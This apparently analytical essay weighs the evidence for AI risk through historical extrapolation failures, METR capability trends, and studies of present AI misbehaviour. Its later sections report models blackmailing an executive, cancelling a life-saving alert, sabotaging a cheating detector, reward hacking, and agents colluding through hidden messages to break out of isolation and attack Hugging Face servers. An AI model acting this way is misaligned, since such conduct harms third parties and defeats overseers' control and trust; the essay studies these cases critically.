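The designers understood nuclear physics very well. Their fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they expected lithium-6 to react while lithium-7 contributed almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also split lithium-7, producing tritium that fueled a great deal of extra fusion. The first American hydrogen bomb, in 1952, had used liquid deuterium instead, so it had not tested this reaction.

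The second failure came in March 2006, when doctors in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero had designed to stimulate certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated a dose five hundred times as large. Within hours all six men had a severe immune reaction and their organs began to fail. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

TeGenero had a good reason to trust the monkey tests. TGN1412 acts on a receptor called CD28, and the part it binds to is the same in macaques and humans. But binding is only an early step in the drug's effect, and the important difference between the species came at a later one. Scientists afterwards found that one class of immune cells carries the receptor in humans but loses it in macaques, so the drug could activate cells in the men that it couldn't activate in the monkeys.

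A more cautious trial would have limited the harm. The doctors dosed the men only about ten minutes apart, too soon to see how the first man reacted before dosing the others. When researchers tried the same antibody again years later, they began at a thousandth of the dose and increased it gradually, and the disaster didn't recur.

The experts underestimated the danger in both of these cases, but extrapolation can also lead to overestimates. Another bomb in the 1954 series, Koon, produced only about a tenth of its expected yield, and few people remember it because it did much less harm.

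### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Experts who calculate the probability of a disaster usually give the probability on the assumption that their argument is correct. Ord and colleagues write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report usually gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster given that the report's argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the risk of disaster is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The first term of the sum is then about one in a billion, and the second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

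Serious flaws in scientific papers are not especially rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They distinguish errors in theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory lacked radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left lithium-7 out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

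The chance of error also grows with the number of steps in an argument. One analysis put the strangelet risk from the American collider below two in a billion for each year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is vastly larger than the risk it was meant to measure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the LHC, but it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of any argument.

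The most important number in the formula is the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is also the hardest to estimate. If an engineer makes a mistake in showing that a bridge is safe, the bridge will probably stand anyway. The remaining risk depends on whether there was a plausible way for the disaster to happen. Ord and colleagues say this is why their formula doesn't imply that we shouldn't drop a pencil. Nobody knows of any way in which dropping one could destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

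The correction matters most for extreme estimates and barely changes a figure like 10%. It can lower an estimate as well as raise one. Suppose someone has an argument that superintelligence would be 99% likely to cause disaster, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case they would put the risk at 30%. Their overall estimate should be about 85%. Checking the same argument further can reduce the chance of a flaw, but a second argument with different assumptions is more useful because it may still hold if the first one fails.

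### Four conditions for a good extrapolation

A good extrapolation needs a shared mechanism, meaning that whatever produces the effect in the observed cases also operates in the unobserved one. AI forecasters partly meet this requirement. If developers build a superintelligence with something like present training methods, whatever makes a trained system's goals differ from the intended ones will probably still operate, but it may not if AIs design the superintelligence on some new principle. The TGN1412 trial showed that two systems can match at the step researchers have checked and differ at a later one.

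Such a prediction also needs known scaling, meaning a reason to believe that the effect changes with size in a particular way. Engineers have the Reynolds number, and climate scientists have their rule for carbon dioxide. AI forecasting is weakest on this point. Researchers have measured regular trends in capability, but nobody has an equation that connects capability with the goals a system acquires or its chances of overpowering people.

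The main strength of the inductive case for AI risk is that some of its predictions can be checked before superintelligence exists. Developers release more capable models every few months, so forecasters can predict what the next one will do and compare the prediction with the result. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and the paper concludes that their evidence differs from the evidence about AI only in degree. That is fair, but the difference is large. The engineers had found soot beyond a rubber seal after the coldest previous launch, at about 12°C, and the forecast for *Challenger* was a little below freezing. They were extrapolating by roughly 15 degrees from damage to the same part. Researchers can observe similar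 early failures in AI systems, but they have to stop checking before a system is strong enough to defeat its overseers. Some versions of the threat claim predict that its behaviour will change at that point.

Finally, an extrapolation is much stronger if independent lines of evidence support it. Norton gives the example of the physicist Jean Perrin, who showed that about a dozen methods of measuring the size of atoms gave roughly the same answer. That agreement would have been very unlikely if atoms didn't exist. The threat claim draws on three kinds of evidence: theorems about idealized agents, the comparison with evolution, and experiments in which present models misbehave. They are less independent than Perrin's methods, because each supports the claim only if a superintelligence would pursue its goals persistently and people would be unable to correct it. A mistake about that would weaken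 all three.

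## Extrapolating from the growth of AI capabilities

A forecast of disaster by a given date depends on three claims. The first, that someone will build a superintelligence, has by far the most data behind it. Developers release new models every few months, researchers score them on the same tests, and anyone can draw a curve through the scores and extend it. People who have seen the same curves still disagree about where they lead. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create one.

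### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and suggesting that bets should be over verifiable predictions. He made his arguments in writing instead, and Alexander replied the same way.

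Pinker's first argument is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extend from animals to dull humans, then to clever humans, and finally to an omniscient AI. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

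Alexander answers that he needs only an ordinary comparison: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for placing the limit at any particular point, such as just below human ability. He also reminds Pinker of earlier predictions. In 2022 Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

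That record is a good reason not to treat a model's current failure as a permanent limit. But "each generation has beaten the last" is only a count of past instances, like the observations of Russell's chicken. The stronger part of Alexander's case is his explanation of the trend. He thinks an AI's intelligence depends on its number of parameters and the amount of data it learns from, much as an animal's depends on its number of neurons. If he is right, the trend should continue as long as developers can keep increasing both.

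He also disputes the claim that intelligence isn't one thing. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats and across animal species. He reports that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores among AI models.

The correlation between AI models' skills is weaker evidence than it appears. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but nobody expects adults with bigger feet to know more words. AI models' skills may likewise have risen together because developers were adding computing power and data of every kind at once. The correlation gives good reason to expect broad improvement if developers add more of both, but less reason to expect that a skill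 that has lagged so far will catch up.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes a narrower objection about the units used to measure intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and projected human-level AI by 2027 by extending straight lines. Ranking models is enough to say that one is smarter than another, but extending a straight line also requires the steps between them to be equal. Nobody has shown that the distance from preschool to primary school equals the distance from primary school to high school.

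Alexander objects that the reasoning behind such worries would also lead to absurd conclusions. He cites a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be larger than people because "size" is not a single quantity, since a snake is long but not tall. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. An AI that far exceeded the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks would be a superintelligence even if the tasks had nothing in common, so one could be built even if Pinker is right about intelligence. Pinker's argument is a stronger objection to the forecast, because if abilities are separate, a rising average is weak evidence about the slowest to improve.

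The history of board games supports Alexander's view that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. Chess programs improved for decades, passed the world champion in the 1990s and kept improving, and Go programs did the same twenty years later. But a chess program can play itself millions of times overnight, while testing a drug requires waiting to see whether patients get better. Pinker's point about experiments is therefore a reason to expect AI to improve faster in mathematics than in medicine, but not a reason to expect it to stop at human level in either.

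### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, measures progress in minutes of human work, which at least are equal steps. It collects tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take skilled people, though it has to estimate many of the longest times. Each model attempts the tasks several times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

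p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person t minutes, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half.

A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with tasks that take a person five hours. In November 2025 METR first estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the longest tasks it could do four times out of five took a person only 27 minutes.

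METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks, estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart is least informative about the most capable models, which matter most to the forecast.

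Unlike most people's jobs, the tasks also come with clear instructions and answers that a program can usually check. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but METR's staff read the code and found none that a project could accept without changes. The usual faults were missing documentation, thin testing and untidy code. A person could fix many of these quickly, and later models may have fewer of them, but a chart based on automatic scoring wouldn't show whether they did.

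### Which years to fit

A time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, is 375 times the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. To reach it, AI's time horizon has to double about 8.6 times. How long this takes depends on which years METR uses to calculate the doubling time.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Time to a working year | Date, counting from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 4.6 years | Mid-2030 |
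| From 2023 | 131 days | 3.1 years | End of 2028 |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 years | End of 2027 |

All the rows are based on the same tasks and the same kind of curve. Errors in the starting value matter much less. Lowering it by 20% adds about a third of a doubling, or a month at the fastest rate. Requiring an 80% success rate and starting from 27 minutes would delay the dates by ten months to two years if that horizon grew at the same rates.

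The data alone don't determine which row to use. A longer period includes more models and so reduces the effect of luck, but it is misleading if the trend changed partway through. The trend may have changed in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering and rewarding them for answers that a computer could check. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on it rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But a new training method might produce rapid gains for only a few years. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's stricter 80% horizon at 4.2 months, which is close to the middle row.

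Even if one of these dates is right, an AI that succeeds half the time at year-long programming projects would not necessarily be a superintelligence. It might be hopeless at running a company. It might also finish such a project in an afternoon, which no person could do, but the time horizon wouldn't show that either, because it measures only how long tasks take people.

### Exponential growth and S-curves

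Something that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals for ever. An S-curve starts in the same way but flattens as it approaches a ceiling. If x is the value that exponential growth would give at some moment, and K is the ceiling, the standard S-curve gives:

y = x / (1 + x / K)

When x is 1% of the ceiling, y is only about 1% lower than x, and when x is 10% of the ceiling, y is 9% lower. The curves separate clearly only as x gets close to the ceiling. When x reaches the ceiling, y is half that value.

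If AI systems will never get beyond a horizon of one working year, a 12-hour horizon is only 0.6% of that ceiling, and the scores so far would look almost exactly as they would if the ceiling were a century or didn't exist. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to show the difference. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval that ran from under two hours to over twenty. The likelihood ratio between these hypotheses is therefore close to 1, as it is for green and grue emeralds. More measurements of the same kind won't help until growth is about to slow, and by then the forecast will have lost most of its value.

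This growth cannot continue forever. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a training run that cost a billion dollars this year would cost more than the world's annual output within fourteen years. But even in the slowest row of the table, the trend reaches a working year in less than five years, so the eventual limit is little reassurance if growth can continue for a decade first.

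To predict when a growth curve will bend, forecasters need to know what drives the growth and what will obstruct it. From the 1970s to the early 2000s, the clock speed of computer processors rose from a few megahertz to more than three gigahertz. Then it almost stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot, though the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Someone who had only graphs of the two trends would have had no reason to treat them differently, but an engineer who understood heat could have foreseen trouble for clock speed. For AI, forecasters need to know how electricity, chips, money and data will drive or limit growth, and whether AI can take over the work of improving AI.

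That last possibility could bend the curve upwards. AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, gave weight to a curve on which each doubling takes about a tenth less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 89 days, the horizon reaches a working year after about a year and a half rather than two, and becomes infinite after about two and a half years. AI 2027 defends this strange result by arguing that an AI that could match people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, the curve must have shot upwards at some point. The argument is valid, but it assumes that such an AI will exist, so it can't be evidence that one will.

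### How dated forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, and in its story superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noted in November 2026 that the year was about six weeks away. He quoted the authors' statement that 2027 was their modal, or single most likely, year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". (The extermination that he quotes at the start of his essay comes in mid-2030.)

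The difference between a mode and a median affects what would count as a failure. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive in 2027. If it doesn't, that would be rather weak evidence against the forecast. *AI 2027* has the modal year in its title, which invites a harsher verdict.

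In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with what had happened so far. It found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025, but the best models then scored about 75%. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the events predicted for late 2027 would happen in the first half of 2029.

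This is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, though the forecasters graded it themselves. It also covers only the least controversial part of the scenario, the period up to the end of 2025, in which companies make somewhat better products. The explosive part comes later and depends on AIs speeding up AI research, so the accuracy of the early predictions is weak support for it.

Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' average answer was 8.6% and the superforecasters' was 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, but the Institute has kept surveying experts, and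 in 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Enthusiasts have also made poor predictions, mostly about jobs. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, although AI now reads many kinds of scan well. Benchmarks can measure how well AI reads scans, but radiologists also talk to surgeons, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for mistakes.

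Experts have underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise, which is good evidence that scores will rise sooner than most people expect. This doesn't by itself show that superintelligence will also arrive sooner than expected, because superintelligence has to succeed at the parts of the work that nobody has managed to score.

### Steinhardt on more being different

All these forecasts assume that the future will contain more of what the curve already measures. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt questioned this in *More Is Different for AI* (2022), a series of essays named after a 1972 article by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt argues that a large enough change in quantity often produces a change in kind. For example, uranium starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together, and a few more cars on a road can turn freely moving traffic into a jam.

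Machine learning has its own examples. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so and much smaller models mostly couldn't. In an effect called grokking, a small network first memorizes the answers to arithmetic problems and fails on new ones. If training continues long after it seems to have stopped helping, the network suddenly begins to solve the new problems too.

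Steinhardt contrasts engineers, who study existing AI systems and expect today's problems to grow or shrink, with philosophers, who imagine the limiting case, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He was trained in the engineering tradition, but thinks sudden changes make the philosophical approach more useful than most engineers admit. For example, someone who had examined only small pieces of uranium would have needed a theory to foresee the bomb. His series also includes an essay arguing that empirical findings generalize surprisingly far, so he isn't recommending that thought experiments replace measurement.

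*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that some of the jumps may come from how researchers score the models. If a model must give a five-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right, gradual improvement on each digit can produce a sharp rise in the score. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right only 8% of the time. At 90% per digit, the figure is 59%, and at 99% it is 95%.

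When a score leaps, forecasters can look for a related quantity that changes smoothly and extrapolate that instead, but they usually find it only after the leap. In practice, people also often care about the score that leaps. An AI that could evade four of the five safeguards containing it would look safely contained until it improved slightly and could evade the fifth, so a smooth growth in capability could suddenly change what the AI is able to do.

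In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of progress on several benchmarks. On one, a test of competition mathematics, the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the following summer, but the actual result was 50.3%. They overestimated progress in reliability, however, as measured by how well models resisted being fooled by deliberately altered images.

### Capability, power and goals

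Capability trends strongly support the prediction that AI will keep getting better, over the next year or two, at work that people can specify and check. Researchers partly understand the mechanism behind this improvement, and forecasters who predicted that it would stall have a long record of being wrong. The trends give weaker support to the prediction that by 2030 AI will complete tasks that take a person a working year, because that needs several more doublings of task length from inputs that can't grow forever. Support is weaker still for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, because that requires abilities the trends don't measure. Predicting that progress will stop before that point is just as much an extrapolation, and people who have predicted this have repeatedly had to revise where progress will stop.

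Even a reliable forecast of superintelligence would leave open how much power it would have. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh observes that physicists don't run the world. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government's authority, and training a model to write excellent code doesn't give it comparable authority. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else commercially, rather than a single AI to outthink us all. One of his readers replied that this shouldn't reassure anyone, because an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective. The reader is right that copying removes one obstacle to power, but a million copies of an AI that nobody trusts would still have to get people to obey them.

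The curves are even less informative about goals. Two models could both finish 12-hour programming tasks half the time and have different reasons for writing good code. One might have been successfully trained to want what its developers intended, while the other has learned that good code keeps it in use. METR would give them the same time horizon, and both would fall on the same trend line. A rising line is about equally likely whether developers are succeeding or failing at alignment, so it can't raise the probability that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours. It does make that possibility more urgent to investigate, and that work has to start with what models do with the abilities they already have.

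## Inferring future conduct from misbehaviour in present systems

In 2023 there was little evidence about whether AI systems develop goals that conflict with their developers'. Hadshar (2023) surveyed that evidence in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* and interviewed six researchers who worked on the danger. She interviewed no sceptics, yet still concluded that the evidence was worrying but inconclusive. One of the six, Victoria Krakovna, guessed that she put about 60% of the weight on theoretical arguments and 40% on examples.

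Hadshar's evidence was strongest for specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers rewarded rather than what they wanted. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points than finishing. Hadshar knew of more than 70 such cases. None was a catastrophe, but a few had affected real people. In 2019, one health-care program used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money is spent on Black patients' care, the program rated them healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

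Hadshar found much less evidence of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it afterwards. A program trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. But this was a demonstration, and nobody could tell whether the program had a goal or only a habit of moving up and to the right. Hadshar thought the theoretical arguments about power-seeking were strong but found no convincing case of it outside toy environments. Language models sometimes produced statements about wanting power or intending to avoid shutdown, but these may only have repeated the kind of thing people write.

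Hadshar offered two explanations for these gaps. Perhaps AI systems don't develop such goals to a harmful degree, or perhaps the systems of 2023 couldn't yet pursue any goal persistently enough to show it. If the second explanation is right, better evidence should have appeared as systems became more persistent, and a good deal of it has.

### Bad code and bad character

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The exchanges contained nothing about AI, politics or morality. The team then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what to do when bored. On eight questions the team had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers.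 The misaligned answers included praise for Nazis, recommendations to take dangerous doses of sleeping pills, and claims that AIs should enslave people. On a larger set of questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

In the experiment's most informative comparison, Betley's team trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but in these exchanges the user asked for it to teach a computer security class. That copy didn't become misaligned. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from what supplying the code implied about the assistant.

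Other researchers soon produced the effect with different training data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used bad medical advice, among other things, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text about morally dubious characters, and they could make the model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The activity each question produced in the model before the extra training partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. The bad examples seem to draw out something the model had already learned from human writing.

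These experiments show that a small fault in training can have wide, unintended effects. They don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong this way, because the researchers deliberately chose bad examples. The experiments also mostly measured the models' statements rather than their actions.

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme that could be cheated in those ways. As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse on measures unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts.

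### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) measured actions, though in a made-up setting. The researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm, often with a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. The model then came across messages revealing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. In a more extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

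When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never misbehaved. Explicit instructions not to harm anyone reduced the misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning".

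Critics object to both the scenario and that description of it. The fullest criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes to use language.

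A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on first seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers took this as evidence that apes could combine words into new meanings. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Nim had learned that signing busily brought treats. After these findings, funding for the field collapsed.

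Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in the AI research. It relies on anecdotes, such as the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Many experiments also lack a control. In a well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told or trained the model to underperform, so it may have been following instructions. Researchers also seldom say in advance what would count as scheming. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, it will waver between them, and nobody will think this dangerous. If the choice is instead between finishing a task and allowing shutdown, the same wavering looks like an attempt at self-preservation.

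They object that the blackmail test put the model under heavy pressure and left it hardly any other way to meet its goal. They compare a model to an actor, whose skill in playing a gangster is no evidence of how he behaves at home.

It is hard to dismiss the blackmail test as anecdotal, because Anthropic reported rates for 16 models and ran controls. But the scenario was contrived to produce blackmail, so we can infer very little from a rate of 96% about how often models would blackmail people in an ordinary office. The test does show that safety training hadn't removed the behaviour, and even a rare situation will come up often if people use a model enough. If a company's models do 500 million runs a day, something that happens once in a million runs will happen about 500 times a day.

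The comparison with actors also fails in an important way, because an actor playing a blackmailer doesn't send the letter, while a model with access to email may well send it. If it does, the executive is blackmailed whether or not the model "really" wants anything, though that question still matters for predicting what the model will do next.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several replies. They grant that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, are improving quickly, and that researchers sometimes have to publish before they have run every control, but they reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. They add that a model that can do harm but is fully compliant is less dangerous, because people can tell it what to do. A year later, many agents in an OpenAI experiment disregarded people's instructions in a scenario that nobody had written.

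### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a closed environment without open internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

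Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

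ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

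METR sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it. Two thirds also cited getting credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 cited helping other agents.

These agents had clear instructions to use only the specified weakness, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would manipulate a person. These concerns rarely changed what agents did. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

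METR acknowledges weaknesses in its investigation. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of some 1,300 very long transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. It couldn't rule out that its AI assistants had lied to it. The criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* applies here too, because words such as "altruism" are an interpretation of text that may not reflect how the model reached its decisions. METR also had no control group of similar agents whose tasks were all possible. But the main facts don't depend on interpreting the agents' reasoning, since Hugging Face found the intruders on its own servers.

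OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test, and says the models' conduct was a byproduct of trying to solve it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. Both may well be right, but that is little reassurance, because Soares's argument doesn't depend on malice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

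The incident also changes one of Hadshar's findings. She used Carlsmith's definition, under which an AI is power-seeking if a problem with its objectives leads it to actively try to gain and keep power in ways its designers didn't intend. By that definition, the agents were seeking power when they collected stolen credentials and took control of another company's servers to cheat on a test, though not much power and not for long.

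### Comparing the explanations

Critics and defenders of the threat claim have proposed four main explanations for this misbehaviour. A model may be imitating its training text, which contains many examples of blackmail and robot rebellion. The prompt may have led it to misbehave. Its training may have rewarded the wrong thing, so that it learned to seek high scores by any means. Or it may have a lasting goal of its own that is hostile to people. The table gives rough estimates of how probable each result would be under each explanation.

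| Explanation | Blackmail in Anthropic's test | Hostile answers after training on bad code | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of training text | Likely | Likely | Rather unlikely |
| A contrived prompt | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Faulty rewards | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
| A lasting hostile goal | Likely | Unlikely | Rather unlikely |

The blackmail test is little help in deciding which explanation is right, because most of them predict the result. The prompt set up a familiar plot in which a cornered AI knows a man's secret, so a model that was only imitating stories would probably blackmail him too.

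Betley's results suggest that the misbehaviour came from imitation. The questions were innocuous, so the prompts can't have caused it, and the team trained the model on examples rather than with rewards. The original model had shown no sign of a hostile goal. Most likely, the training examples taught the model to play an assistant who harms its users, and it filled in the rest of the character from text in its earlier training.

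Faulty rewards best explain the July attack. Developers train such models by rewarding them for passing automatic tests, and these agents spent days trying to get past an automatic test. A contrived prompt is a poor explanation, since OpenAI did not want to provoke an attack, though the impossible tasks and missing safeguards made one more likely. Imitation may account for some of the agents' talk about their "collective", but it doesn't easily explain why so many of them became absorbed in how a scoring program worked.

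If the agents had been hostile to people, we would expect them to have tried to hide from people and to have used their access for something besides the test. METR found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks but showed only rare and weak signs of intending to deceive humans. It cautions that it may have missed some signs.

Events before July also point to rewards. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training was trying to complete a spreadsheet from documents it couldn't open, and attacked one of the few tools it had. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. Some of the agents that set up the message board in July had trained during those weeks. If the notes had helped these agents finish tasks, training may have taught them to work this way. METR's investigation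 didn't cover this question. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months.

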